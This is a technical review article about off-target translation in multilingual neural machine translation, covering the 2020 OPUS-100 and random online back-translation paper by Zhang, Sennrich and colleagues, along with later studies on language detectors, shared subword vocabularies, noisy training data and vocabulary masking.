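# Rico Sennrich and coauthors on off-target translation in multilingual machine translation

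## How a translation model ends up in the wrong language

Off-target translation is machine-translation output in a language other than the one the user requested. It is a typical fault of multilingual neural machine translation (NMT), in which one neural network learns to translate between many language pairs, and it appears mostly on pairs for which the network saw no training examples. The term comes from *Improving Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation and Zero-Shot Translation* (2020), by Biao Zhang and Philip Williams, both then at the University of Edinburgh, Ivan Titov of Edinburgh and Amsterdam, and Rico Sennrich of Zurich and Edinburgh. Later work, such as *LCS* (2024), still credits them with the term. Other groups had described and counted the fault up to four years earlier. Zhang and colleagues measured it in a model with 100 languages and attributed much of that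 model's poor quality on untrained pairs to it.

### One network, many languages

A translation network has an encoder, which turns the source sentence into a series of vectors, and a decoder, which writes the translation from those vectors one word piece at a time. Early systems used a separate network for each language pair, which is impractical for many languages. Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016) noted in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* that Google supported over 100 languages, so covering every pair would in theory take about 100² models.

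Their alternative kept the network the same and changed the input. They put an artificial token, the target-language tag, at the front of each source sentence to mean "into Spanish" or "into German", then trained a single model on the mixed data for all the pairs. The tag is the only part of the input that specifies which language to write. The source language has no label, so the network has to work from the words themselves. The languages also share one subword vocabulary, usually 32,000 word pieces in Google's experiments, so the decoder can pick a piece from any language at every step.

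The training data consists of sentence pairs, and in most large collections one side of each pair is English, because far more people have translated between English and Telugu, for example, than between Telugu and Breton. Such data is called English-centric. English to German is then a supervised direction, because the data includes human translations for it, while French to German is a zero-shot direction, because the data includes none. With English and 99 other languages, there are 198 supervised directions and 99 × 98 = 9,702 zero-shot ones, so 98% of the model's directions are zero-shot.

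The Google paper's surprising result was that a model could translate at all between two languages it had never seen paired in training. Translations are usually scored with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many words and short word sequences an output shares with a human reference translation. A model trained on English–Portuguese and English–Spanish pairs scored 24.75 on Portuguese to Spanish, compared with 31.50 for a model trained on real Portuguese–Spanish data. Results were worse for less related languages. Spanish to Japanese scored 9.14, about half of what the same model scored when it translated through English.

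### Two French sentences

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the fault with two French-to-German outputs from their baseline model. The first source sentence is about finding the key moment, "celui où tu as su que tu l'aimais" (the one when you knew you loved him or her). The model returned the French sentence unchanged.

The second source is a line of European Union prose, "Les États membres ont été consultés et ont approuvé cette proposition." The output was "Les Member States have been consultedés and have approved this proposal." Apart from the French article and the French ending on an English verb, this is a good English translation, but English is the wrong language. The hybrid "consultedés" also shows the effect of the shared vocabulary, which lets the decoder join an English stem to a French suffix as easily as to an English one.

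BLEU is a poor measure of off-target translation. When the reference is in German, good English scores about as low as gibberish, so a low average score can mean that the model translates into German badly or that its output isn't in German at all, and these problems need different fixes.

For the user, off-target translation is a reliability failure more than a matter of style. The user asked for German, and the system returned something else without an error message. A French speaker who knows what German looks like will catch both examples. But people mostly use machine translation for languages they cannot read. Someone translating from Czech to Slovenian who knows neither language has little way to tell that the output is wrong, because it may still be fluent text in some other language.

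### Going through English, or inventing the missing pairs

The standard way to avoid a zero-shot direction is pivot translation, for example from French to English and then from English to German. Both steps are supervised directions, so the tag is only used in combinations seen in training. On Portuguese to Spanish the loss was small, with 30.91 BLEU through English against 31.50 direct. However, pivoting takes about twice as long, and mistakes in the first step carry over into the second. It can also lose distinctions that English doesn't make but both other languages do, such as the familiarity marked by French "tu" and German "du", which both become "you".

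Back-translation addresses the gap by creating training data. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, devised it for a different problem, which was how to use the huge amounts of text that exist in only one language. To improve an English-to-German system, they took real German sentences, had a German-to-English system translate them into English, and trained on the resulting pairs. Only the English source is synthetic, so the decoder still learns to write from real German. This added 2.8 to 3.7 BLEU between English and German in the two directions, whereas pairing the German sentences with an empty source added about half a point for a single English-to-German model.

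The synthetic side of back-translated data need not be very good. Sennrich and colleagues compared back-translations from systems that scored 22.3, 25.0 and 28.3 BLEU. The English-to-German systems trained on them reached 26.0, 26.5 and 26.6, all well above the 23.6 reached without back-translations. This matters for zero-shot translation, where the first French a model produces from German is likely to be poor. Even a rough French translation of the German half of an English–German corpus provides a French-to-German corpus where none existed.

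### Counting wrong-language output

Researchers check the language of a model's outputs with a language detector, a classifier that assigns a text to a language. The off-target rate is the share of outputs that the detector assigns to a wrong language. Zhang and colleagues report the complement, which they call translation-language accuracy, so an accuracy of 87% is an off-target rate of 13%.

The number depends on the accuracy of the language detector they used, langdetect, a free port of an older Google library. The PyPI page for *langdetect 1.0.7* lists 55 languages and includes a warning that results for short or ambiguous text can change from one run to the next. Its example is "Otec matka syn" (father, mother, son), which langdetect scores as 57% Slovak, 29% Polish and 13% Czech, though the words are correct in both Slovak and Czech.

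The 2020 results hint at how much this matters. Zhang and colleagues also scored a pivot system made of separate bilingual models, each with real training data for its step and only one target language. The detector still classified about 15% of the system's output as being in the wrong language. Some of that output may really have been in the wrong language, because the training data was noisy, but a system that works properly gets an off-target rate of roughly 15% on this test, so that is a better baseline than zero for judging other systems.

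Detectors have improved since, though not on the hard cases. *CHALIS* (Tichý and Libovický, 2026) collected sentences that native speakers or advanced students accepted in two related languages, such as "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem"), which is valid in both Czech and Slovak. The Czech–Slovak sentences average about six words. OpenLID, a widely used detector, labelled 91% of them Czech, while another, FastText, labelled 62% of them Slovak. Because each detector must choose exactly one language, a translation system asked for Slovak would look much worse under OpenLID than under FastText, even with identical output.

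Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian are harder still to tell apart. Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenLID-v3* that half of the "Bosnian" in one big web collection was Serbian in Latin script. Their detector does better, but in a test on parliamentary debates, only about one in nine of the sentences it labelled Bosnian were Bosnian, partly because the test had few Bosnian sentences.

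### What researchers knew before 2020

The first count of wrong-language output dates from about the time the method was introduced. In *Toward Multilingual Neural Machine Translation with Universal Encoder and Decoder*, Ha, Niehues and Waibel (2016) built a tagged multilingual model at the same time as Google and tested it on German to French without German–French data. They found that 9.7% of the sentences were in the wrong language. They also noticed that once the first word comes out in the wrong language, the following words tend to stay in that language, since the decoder conditions each word on the ones before it.

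A year later, the same group called this the "language bias problem". In *Effective Strategies in Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation*, Ha, Niehues and Waibel (2017) tried to fix it by removing words from every language but the target from the vocabulary during decoding, which they could do because their system labelled each word with its language. German to Dutch rose from 14.95 to 16.02 BLEU and German to Romanian from 10.83 to 11.00, but pivoting scored 19.12 and 15.04. In their system, ensuring the right language was therefore not enough to produce a good translation. By May 2019, the tendency to translate into the wrong language had its own paragraph in a review of the field, *A Brief Survey of Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*.

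Two other papers from 2019 investigated the cause. In *The Missing Ingredient in Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation*, Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues (2019) trained a model on English–French and English–German data and sorted its zero-shot output by language. Of the sentences that should have been German, 54% were German, 34% were French and 12% were English. In the opposite direction, 60% were correctly in French. Zero-shot translation scored more than eight BLEU points below pivoting through English in both directions. When the researchers scored only the sentences in the right language, using the previous year's test set, the gap shrank to 0.5 points in one direction and 2.7 in the other. Most of the gap therefore came from output in the wrong language, and the rest from poor translation.

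They argued that the model never learned to connect the tag with the output language because French and German sentences had always been translated into English during training. Their remedy was an extra training objective that pushed the encoder's vectors for a French or German sentence towards those for its English translation. This brought zero-shot scores level with pivoting. They also reported that the error hardly occurred with a small five-language set of TED talks, in which the same English sentences recur across all the pairs.

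Gu, Wang and colleagues (2019) express the same idea as a formula in *Improved Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation via Ignoring Spurious Correlations*. Let i be the source language, j the requested language and z the output language. Ideally z depends only on j, so the mutual information I(i; z), which measures how much the source language reveals about the output language, is zero. English-centric data is far from this ideal because every non-English source is translated into English, which makes the tag redundant for half of the training examples. Ordinary training favors whatever makes the reference translations more probable, so it does not discourage the model from using the source language instead of the tag to choose the output language.

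Gu and colleagues estimated I(i; z) during training, using a language detector to determine z, and found that zero-shot BLEU fell as I(i; z) rose. In one Russian-to-Chinese example, the output is Chinese early in training, then includes some English words, and is entirely English by the end. Meanwhile, translation in the supervised directions kept improving, so a developer who watches only those scores will keep training past the best zero-shot model.

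The shortcut cannot fully explain off-target translation, however. It would lead a model to write English, but in Arivazhagan and colleagues' French-to-German output, French sentences outnumbered English ones by almost three to one.

Back-translation was one of the remedies Gu and colleagues tested. They generated synthetic pairs for every zero-shot direction and retrained from scratch. On United Nations documents in Arabic, Chinese, Russian and English, average zero-shot BLEU rose from 15.0 to 37.1, just short of the 37.6 from pivoting. But this experiment had only six zero-shot directions. The number grows with the square of the number of languages, and translating a whole corpus for each of 9,702 directions is impractical. In 2020 it was still unclear whether back-translation could work at that scale, and Zhang and colleagues developed random online back-translation to find out.

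### OPUS-100

Previous studies with around 100 languages had used unreleased in-house data, so Zhang and colleagues built and published OPUS-100, a dataset of about 55 million sentence pairs, each with English on one side, covering 100 languages including English. They drew it from OPUS, a public archive of translated text that includes film subtitles, software documentation and the Bible. They did not curate the data or balance the kinds of text. For each language pair, they combined everything available and randomly sampled up to 1 million pairs for training, plus 2,000 each for validation and testing where there was enough. Some of the resulting sentences are not in the language they are labelled as.

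They were stricter about leakage and filtered out any sentence they had already sampled, even for another language, so an English sentence from the Portuguese training data could not appear in the Hindi test set.

The amount of data per language is very uneven. Of the 99 languages paired with English, 44 have the full million sentence pairs, 73 have at least 100,000 and 95 have at least 10,000. Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, has 624. The list also has separate entries for Bosnian, Croatian, Serbian and Serbo-Croatian, which no language detector could reliably tell apart.

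The zero-shot evaluation uses separate test sets of 2,000 sentence pairs for each of the 15 pairings of Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, French, German and Russian. These languages are relatively easy for the detector to identify because they use four scripts and only Dutch and German are close relatives, although a short Dutch sentence can still be mistaken for Afrikaans. They are also easier for the model to translate, since all six have the full million training pairs. The paper's zero-shot scores therefore cover 30 of 9,702 directions, all between languages with ample training data, and don't directly measure performance on directions such as Yoruba to Welsh.

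## The 2020 paper: missing training pairs as the cause, back-translation as the remedy

Zhang and colleagues argued that a 100-language model has two separate problems. It has too little capacity, because one network must share its parameters among 198 supervised directions. It also translates into the wrong language, which they attributed to the lack of training pairs for zero-shot directions such as French to German. If they were right, a larger network should improve translation in general but leave the off-target rate high, and only new training pairs should lower it. They tested a larger network and new training pairs, separately and together.

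### Adding capacity

The capacity shortage shows up in the supervised directions. The baseline was a six-layer Transformer, the standard translation network. On German, Chinese, Breton and Telugu, it averaged 15.35 BLEU when translating from English, while separate bilingual models averaged 20.28. When translating into English, it scored higher than the bilingual models, 23.35 to 21.23. Half of its training examples had English as the target, which gave the decoder ample training in producing English, while the other 99 languages shared the remaining half.

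The simplest remedy was to make the model deeper, with up to 24 layers in both the encoder and the decoder. Two other changes gave each target language some parameters of its own. A Transformer repeatedly normalizes its vectors by subtracting the mean, dividing by the standard deviation, multiplying by a learned vector g and adding a learned vector b. All languages normally share g and b, but language-aware layer normalization gives each target language its own pair. The second change, a language-aware linear transformation between the encoder and decoder, multiplies the encoder's output by a matrix specific to the target language. The vectors have 512 entries, so each matrix has 512 × 512 = 262,144 parameters. For 100 languages, this adds about 26 million parameters to a model that otherwise has about 100 million.

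With all of these changes, the 24-layer model raised average BLEU on supervised directions from 19.50 to 23.96 out of English and from 27.60 to 31.36 into English, across 94 languages. The language-specific parts helped most where data was scarce, adding 5.8 BLEU on translation from English into languages with fewer than 100,000 training pairs.

Zero-shot translation improved only slightly, with BLEU rising from 3.97 to 5.24 and language accuracy from 36% to 48%. Pivoting through bilingual models scored 12.98 BLEU. Zhang and colleagues concluded that weak capacity was not the main cause. Their 12-layer model supports this, because it did worse than the 24-layer one on supervised directions but slightly better on zero-shot ones (5.41 BLEU and 51% accuracy). Gu and colleagues had seen a similar pattern during training, when supervised scores kept rising as zero-shot scores fell.

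It is surprising that the language-specific parts didn't help more, because they supply the target language at every normalization step, in addition to the tag. In the six-layer model they raised accuracy from 32% to 45%, but BLEU only from 3.49 to 4.02. The paper gives no reason. Plausibly, the German matrix trains only on English sentences because the data is English-centric, so a French sentence gives it input unlike anything it has trained on.

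### Random online back-translation, step by step

The other repair was random online back-translation (ROBT), which fine-tunes a fully trained multilingual model, meaning it trains the model further, on a modified task. The steps below show the procedure for each example in a batch, using an invented English–German pair.

1. Take the real pair, "The committee rejected the proposal" and "Der Ausschuss lehnte den Vorschlag ab", with German as the target.
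2. Draw one of the other 99 languages at random, each with equal probability. Suppose the draw gives French.
3. Put the French tag in front of the German sentence and have the current model translate it. The result may be poor, perhaps "Le committee a rejected la proposition."
4. Put the German tag in front of this output, pair it with the original German sentence, and add the new pair to the batch. The real English–German pair stays in.
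5. Update the model on the enlarged batch. The updated model then back-translates the next one.

The model now has a French-to-German example, which the original data lacked. German-to-French translation improves in the same way, because the method also draws German for some English–French pairs. As training continues, each direction supplies better source sentences for the other.

One risk is that the model learns from its own bad French. Zhang and colleagues say only that the French may be poor at first, but that the model still gets a signal for translating French into German. They don't explain further, but the method probably tolerates bad French because only the source side is synthetic, as in ordinary back-translation, so the model is never trained to write "Le committee a rejected". Sennrich and colleagues had expected this to make back-translation more tolerant of noise than self-training,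 which uses the machine's own output as the target.

The same reasoning applies to back-translations in the wrong language, which must be common at the start, since the base model's zero-shot accuracy is only 36%. If the model produces English when given the French tag, the new pair is another English-to-German example. If it copies the German, the new pair has a German tag and German on both sides. Neither pair trains the model to translate French, but in both cases the tag matches the language of the target sentence, so training on them does not teach the model to ignore the tag.

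### How much of the practice is zero-shot

About 49.5% of the algorithm's synthetic pairs are in zero-shot directions. The paper doesn't give this figure, but it follows from the algorithm's steps. Half the training examples have English as the target. For these, the model translates the English into another language, such as Finnish, and the new Finnish-to-English pair is in a direction that is already supervised. For the other half, the model translates the target sentence into English one time in 99, which again gives a supervised direction. Because the real pairs stay in the batch, zero-shot pairs make up about a quarter of all the examples the model sees during fine-tuning.

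The alternative was to translate the whole corpus in advance for every zero-shot direction, as Gu and colleagues had done with four languages. OPUS-100 has about 55 million non-English sentences, and translating each into 98 other languages would require about 5.4 billion translations. In 2015, Sennrich and colleagues needed about a week on one graphics card to back-translate 3.6 million sentences. At that speed, 5.4 billion would take 29 years, though hardware has improved a great deal since.

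ROBT translates each sentence in the current batch once, into one randomly chosen language, using greedy decoding, which takes the most probable word piece at each step without comparing alternatives. A batch holds about 50,000 word pieces on the target side. If a sentence averages 25 of them, that is 2,000 sentences per step, and the full 100,000 steps of fine-tuning require about 200 million translations. Most of the reduction in computation comes from choosing languages at random, which would also work offline. Translating online lets the translations improve with the model, and developers can stop once the scores level off.

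### Results

Fine-tuning with ROBT changed the zero-shot scores far more than extra capacity had. The scores below are averages over the 30 test directions. "Language-specific parts" means both the normalization and the matrices.

| System | BLEU before ROBT | BLEU after ROBT | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 6 layers | 3.97 | 10.11 | 36.0% | 86.1% |
| 6 layers, language-specific parts | 4.02 | 11.23 | 45.4% | 87.4% |
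| 12 layers, language-specific parts | 5.41 | 12.62 | 51.4% | 88.0% |
| 24 layers, language-specific parts | 5.24 | 14.08 | 47.9% | 87.7% |
| Pivoting, bilingual models | 12.98 | – | 84.9% | – |
| Pivoting, 24-layer multilingual model | 14.71 | 14.78 | 84.8% | 85.1% |

The base model's accuracy rose by 50 points with no change to its architecture, but most models lost about half a BLEU point on supervised directions. The 24-layer model fell from 23.96 to 23.36 out of English and from 31.36 to 30.98 into English. These results are the best evidence for treating the faults as separate, because added capacity helped supervised translation a lot and zero-shot translation very little, while ROBT greatly improved zero-shot translation and made supervised translation slightly worse.

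The experiment has no control model trained for another 100,000 steps without back-translation. But longer ordinary training probably doesn't explain the gain, since it tended to make zero-shot translation worse in Gu and colleagues' experiments.

Whether direct translation beats pivoting depends on the pivot system. After ROBT, the 24-layer model beat the bilingual pivot by 1.1 BLEU, but those bilingual models had only six layers, and deeper bilingual models scored almost two points higher in a separate test on translation from English. Pivoting with the 24-layer model itself is a fairer comparison, and direct translation still trailed it by 0.63 BLEU. But direct translation needs one decoding pass instead of two, so a developer could reasonably accept that loss.

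Zero-shot BLEU levelled off after only a few thousand steps of fine-tuning. Again assuming 25 word pieces per sentence, the model would see only about 550 synthetic French-to-German pairs in 3,000 steps, far too few to learn a language pair from scratch. More likely, a million training pairs between each language and English had already taught the model to translate from French and into German, and it needed relatively little fine-tuning to combine the two.

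Zhang and colleagues also restricted the random draw to the six languages in the zero-shot test, using the six-layer model with language-specific parts. A German sentence was then paired with French one time in five instead of one in 99, yet BLEU rose only from 11.23 to 11.98. They concluded that the number of directions is not the method's biggest bottleneck. This partly answers a later criticism by Yang, Eriguchi and colleagues (2021), who objected in *Improving Multilingual Translation by Representation and Gradient Regularization* that back-translation needs an amount of synthetic data that grows quadratically with the number of languages. That is true of translating the corpus for every direction, but ROBT got most of its benefit from a small sample.

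Their other objection, that back-translation harms the supervised directions, does apply. The loss may be due to scale, since Gu and colleagues' four- and five-language models improved slightly on supervised directions after back-translation.

### What the headline gain consists of

In the abstract, Zhang and colleagues report an improvement of about 10 BLEU. That figure compares the base model without ROBT (3.97) with the 24-layer model after ROBT (14.08), so it includes the effect of a much larger network. ROBT alone added 6.14 points to the base model and 8.84 to the 24-layer one.

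Model capacity also matters more than it appears to before ROBT. The 24-layer model scored 1.27 BLEU higher than the base model before fine-tuning and 3.97 higher after it. A larger network translates better, but the benefit barely shows while half its output is in the wrong language.

Language accuracy can't explain the differences between the fine-tuned models, which all scored between 86% and 88%, slightly above the pivot systems. Scores seem to top out near that level. *LCS*, a 2024 method that changes how the network receives the target language, reached 85% on the same dataset and 87% on a cleaned version. After ROBT, copying and English together made up less than 3% of the output, but the detector still assigned 11–12% to some other language. Yang and colleagues' detector, FastText, classified 4.85% of the human reference translations and 4.2% of pivot output as off-target. Most of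 the 12–14% classified as off-target after ROBT is therefore probably detector error, and a gain of a point or two at this level means little.

In the paper's abstract, Zhang and colleagues call off-target translation "the major source" of poor zero-shot performance, but in the results section they conclude only that it is "one source". They report an average correlation of 0.92–0.93 between language accuracy and BLEU, and infer that better accuracy explains the improvement "to a large extent".

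The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Some of it arises simply because output in the wrong language gets a low BLEU score. ROBT also trains the model to translate French into German as well as to follow the tag, so both scores would rise even if much of the gain came from better translation.

A rough calculation helps separate the two effects. If wrong-language output scores zero, dividing BLEU by accuracy gives the score on correct-language output. For the base model, that score rises from about 11.0 before ROBT to 11.7 after, so nearly all of its gain would have come from writing in the right language. For the 24-layer model, it rises from 10.9 to 16.1, so its translations must have improved as well. Dividing BLEU this way is only approximate, and the sentences that come out in the right language may be the easier ones. Scoring only the correct-language sentences, as Arivazhagan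 and colleagues did in 2019, would be a better test, but Zhang and colleagues don't report those scores.

Experiments that change the data are better evidence about the cause than the correlation is. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned an OPUS-100 model on small sets of genuine translations, with up to 2,000 sentence pairs for each zero-shot pairing in the test. The off-target rate fell from 65.8% to 3.7%, and BLEU rose from 5.07 to 13.24. So adding the missing pairs also works with a small number of genuine translations. But supervised translation lost about five BLEU points in each direction, ten times the loss from ROBT, perhaps because ROBT keeps the original training pairs in every batch.

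Correcting the language without new training improved translation quality much less. In *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation*, Yang, Lee and Tadepalli (2024) used a language detector to steer an OPUS-100 model's output. This cut the off-target rate from 65.8% to 25.3% but added only 0.9 BLEU, so many of the sentences forced into the right language must still have been poor translations. "One source" is therefore the safer description, and ROBT's success probably depends on the additional translation training as well as the change of language.

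Zhang and colleagues also state in a footnote that ROBT improves all zero-shot directions, because it picks languages at random and doesn't favor those in the test. Random selection means every direction can get some training, but the test covers only well-resourced languages, so it cannot show whether that training helps when the model can barely write the chosen language.

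## Other explanations: shared word pieces, English as the only bridge, noisy data

In a paper published later in 2020, Sennrich and two colleagues at Zurich looked for a different cause of off-target translation, in how developers choose and prepare the training data. *Subword Segmentation and a Single Bridge Language Affect Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation* (Rios, Müller and Sennrich, 2020) covers only five languages, pairing English with French, Czech, German and Finnish, with about 5 million sentence pairs for each pairing.

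### Scores that change from run to run

Rios and colleagues trained the same model three times from different random starting points. Average BLEU differed between runs by at most 0.24 on the supervised directions, but by up to 6.28 on the zero-shot directions. German to Czech, for example, averaged 8.9 with a standard deviation of 5.1. Pivot translation was stable across runs. They suspect that many different networks are about equally good at the supervised directions, and that nothing in training determines how each one handles an unseen combination of source language and tag.

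This is a problem for any zero-shot result from a single run, and Zhang and colleagues give only one score per model. Scores on OPUS-100 seem to vary less, though. In *An Empirical Investigation of Word Alignment Supervision*, Raganato, Vázquez and colleagues (2021) trained a six-layer model on it three times and got 4.59 zero-shot BLEU with a standard deviation of 0.21. ROBT's gains of 6 to 9 points are far too large to be luck, but the 12-layer model's lead of 0.17 BLEU over the 24-layer one before ROBT could easily be, so it is weak evidence about capacity.

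### Copying through shared word pieces

The five-language model often copied its input. In the training data, source and target sentences shared 9.7% of their subwords, while in zero-shot translation the source and the output shared 24.8%.

Rios and colleagues suspected that the subword vocabulary contributed to off-target translation. Developers usually build this vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring letters or pieces. They normally run it once on the combined text of all languages, so a name breaks into the same pieces in English and German, which trains the network to copy pieces unchanged. Rios and colleagues ran the algorithm separately for each language, so that the same name can break differently in each. Languages still shared any identical pieces they produced.

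Zero-shot BLEU rose from 15.4 to 20.5, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 3.14 to 0.43. The overlap between source and output dropped to 7.0%. Supervised BLEU fell from 31.6 to 31.2, which is within the variation between runs. These gains required no new training pairs, real or synthetic, so missing pairs cannot fully explain the poor baseline.

The importance of segmentation in other settings depends on how often models copy the source. In *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2023) found that 15% of an 11-language model's off-target output copied the source and 77% was in English.

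### English as the only bridge

Rios and colleagues tested whether English-centric data caused the English output by adding a little data without English. They added about 350,000 French–Finnish sentence pairs and the same number of Czech–German pairs to roughly 20 million pairs with English. Each of the four languages then had one partner other than English. Six directions, such as French to German, still had no training data. BLEU on these six rose from 20.9 to 24.0, slightly above the 23.7 from pivoting. Both models used language-specific segmentation, so this gain was in addition to the earlier one from segmentation.

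The share of English output fell from 1.7% to 0.8%, as they had predicted. But fewer translations into the wrong language can explain only a small part of the 3.1-point gain in BLEU. Language accuracy rose from 93.6% to 95.3%, so even if every corrected sentence went from 0 to 24 BLEU, that would add only 0.4 points. Most of the improvement must have come from better translation of sentences that were already in the right language.

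### Training examples in the wrong language

Zhang and colleagues had not curated OPUS-100. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Uncertainty in Zero-Shot Translation*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2022) ran a language detector over the part of its training data that pairs English with German, French, Romanian, Chinese and Japanese. In 5.8% of the examples, the target sentence was in the wrong language, nearly always the language of the source, and about half of these targets were copies of the source sentence. When an English subtitle is tagged for German but its "translation" is the same English subtitle, the example trains the model to ignore the tag.

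The detector may overstate the problem. It flagged about 9% of the German, French and Romanian examples but only about 1% of the Chinese and Japanese ones, which are hard to mistake for English. Removing flagged examples still helped, but the relative effect of removing copies or other flagged sentences depended on the tags. In a model with only a target-language tag, on the source side, removing the copies cut the zero-shot off-target rate from 32.1% to 12.3%, while removing only the other flagged sentences cut it to 31.1%. In a model with a source-language tag in the encoder and the target-language tag in the decoder, the two removals had similar effects, cutting the rate from 20.6% to 14.0% for the copies and to 15.0% for the others.

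Wang and colleagues also examined the decoder's probabilities. In French-to-German translation, about 39% of the probability went to pieces outside the German vocabulary, whereas in supervised directions nearly all of it stayed within the target language. Their remedy, vocabulary masking, rules those pieces out while the model is translating. Let V be the set of pieces that occur in German training text and s(y) the decoder's raw score for piece y. Then

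P(y) = exp(s(y)) / Σ exp(s(y′)), summing over all y′ in V,

if y is in V, and P(y) = 0 otherwise. Ha and colleagues had restricted the vocabulary in a similar way in 2017, with modest gains.

On the full OPUS-100, the off-target rate started at 92.7%. Cleaning the data alone cut it to 45.0%, masking alone to 23.1%, and both together to 16.4%. BLEU rose from 1.2 to 10.0, and translation in the supervised directions did not get worse.

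This weakens the 2020 diagnosis, because Zhang and colleagues based it on the same data, uncleaned. The off-target rate halved after cleaning, even though the cleaned data still contained no zero-shot pairs. But noise doesn't explain everything, since the off-target rate in the supervised directions was only 1.8% with the uncleaned data. Noise seems to matter most where the model has no genuine pairs to outweigh it. If so, both explanations are partly right.

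The starting rate of 92.7% is much higher than the 64% of the 2020 paper's base model, but the two figures come from different tests. Wang and colleagues used TED talks in 20 directions, and their languages included Japanese and Romanian but not Arabic, Dutch or Russian. They also used a wider network, much larger training batches and a different detector. Raganato and colleagues' model had an off-target rate of 69% on the 2020 paper's directions, and Yang and colleagues' model had a rate of 66%, so the 2020 figure is more typical. Because the tests differ, the 16.4% after cleaning and masking is also not comparable with the 12–14% after ROBT.

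Noise might also explain why a more direct remedy did little on OPUS-100. Attention heads select which parts of the source the decoder reads, and Raganato and colleagues trained one of them to focus on the language tag as well as the matching source word. Language accuracy rose from 65% to 86% on a news dataset, but only from 30.5% to 32.0% on OPUS-100. Attending to the tag is less useful if thousands of training examples pair it with the wrong language. Raganato and colleagues did not test this explanation and instead point to differences in dataset size.

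### Sharing pieces on the input side and on the output side

Chen and colleagues also blame the shared vocabulary, but for a different reason from Rios and colleagues. Chen's model paired English with ten languages and was off-target 29% of the time across 90 zero-shot directions. Scarce data did not fully account for this, since the rate was 27% between two well-resourced languages, higher than the 21% from well-resourced into poorly resourced ones.

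Similarity between languages predicted the rate better. They measured it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(A‖B) = Σ A(x) log(A(x) / B(x)),

where A(x) and B(x) are the frequencies of piece x in the two languages. The divergence is zero when the frequencies are identical and grows as they differ. Its correlation with the off-target rate averaged −0.77, so the more alike two languages were, the more often the model strayed.

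Similar languages share more than word pieces, so Chen and colleagues then changed the vocabulary directly. Giving each language its own pieces in the decoder, so that German "in" and English "in" became separate entries, cut the off-target rate from 29% to 5%. Separating the encoder's pieces as well raised it to 84%. They think that without any shared pieces, the model links the input language directly to an output language without using the tag. In English-centric data, a piece that exists only in French is always paired with an English translation.

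Separate decoder vocabularies enlarge the model from 308 million parameters to 515 million. The cheaper method, language-aware vocabulary sharing, splits only the pieces that cause the most overlap:

1. Build a common vocabulary of 54,000 pieces instead of the usual 64,000.
2. For every piece and every pair of languages, take the lower of the piece's two frequencies. The result is high only when both languages use the piece often.
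3. Starting from the highest values, add separate versions of the piece for the two languages, until 10,000 new entries bring the vocabulary back to 64,000.
4. Train as usual, and strip the language labels from the output.

In one French output, common words such as "a", "les" and "du" carry French labels, while "depuis" does not. With this change in the decoder, the off-target rate was 8%, and neither model size nor training compute increased. The change also made masking more effective. Masking reduced the French-to-German rate from 15% to 11% with the split vocabulary, but only from 38% to 36% with the ordinary one, presumably because a German mask still allows many of the pieces needed to write English.

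The method helps less in models with more languages. On OPUS-100 it lowered the off-target rate from 72% to 58%, and BLEU was still only 2.3. In a retest on 41 languages in *Registering Source Tokens to Target Language Spaces in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2025), the rate fell from 48% to 43% in a 12-layer model and from 27% to 22% in a 24-layer one.

Other results seem to show that sharing word pieces between languages helps. Rios and colleagues got a zero-shot BLEU of 20.5 with shared pieces. When they kept the same segmentation but labelled every piece with its language, on both sides of the network, BLEU fell to 4.7, or to 12.7 if they ignored the labels in scoring. Tan and Monz (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Variations in Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation Performance*, compared 1,560 zero-shot directions among 40 languages and found better translation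 between languages with more pieces in common.

These findings are compatible if shared word pieces affect the encoder and decoder differently. In the encoder, they help the network represent French and English sentences similarly, so what it learned from English input carries over to French. In the decoder, they make it easier for the network to switch from one language to another. Chen and colleagues' two experiments fit this account, since separating the languages' pieces helped when limited to the decoder but did severe damage when extended to the encoder.

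A more recent experiment supports the part about input. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of otherwise similar bilingual language models, one with word pieces shared between its two languages and one without. They then used English examples to teach each model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When tested on German sentences, the English–German model with shared pieces was right 69% of the time and the one without was right 35% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing. This experiment tested comprehension, so it doesn't measure the risk of writing in the wrong language.

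Tan and Monz's result is also about translation quality, not whether the output is in the right language. Spanish and Portuguese could well be easy to translate between even if models often mix them up.

### Cause or symptom

Tan and Monz go further, arguing that off-target translation is more likely a symptom than the main cause of poor zero-shot quality. Among directions with an off-target rate below 5%, scores still ranged from 0.1 to 34.6 spBLEU, a version of BLEU that counts standard word pieces so that it works across writing systems. The best single predictor they found was how well the model translated from English into the target language. That score and the score for translating from the source language into English together explained 61% of the variation between directions, and adding vocabulary overlap raised this to 80%.

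The 2020 paper's results fit this. After ROBT, the models were nearly equal in language accuracy, but BLEU ranged from 9.67 for a six-layer model with a simplified attention mechanism to 14.08 for the 24-layer model. The small difference in accuracy accounts for only about 0.2 of those 4.4 points.

But this only shows that a translation in the right language can still be poor. In Wang and colleagues' six-language model, correcting the language improved the translations, which it should not have done if off-target output were merely a symptom. They divided the test sentences by whether the original model had used the right language. Masking, which leaves the trained network unchanged, raised the off-target group's score from 2.2 BLEU to 10.7, and masking plus cleaner data raised it to 13.5. The other group stayed at about 15. The original model could evidently already translate most of the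 off-target sentences, and the main problem with its output for them was the wrong language.

Even when Chen and colleagues' remedies get the output into the right language, much of the translation error can remain. All four rows start from the same model, which scored 10.2 BLEU with 29% of its output off-target.

| Remedy | Off-target rate | Zero-shot BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Language-aware vocabulary sharing | 8% | 12.1 |
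| Separate decoder vocabularies | 5% | 12.4 |
| Back-translation | 1% | 16.4 |
| Vocabulary sharing and back-translation | 0% | 16.8 |

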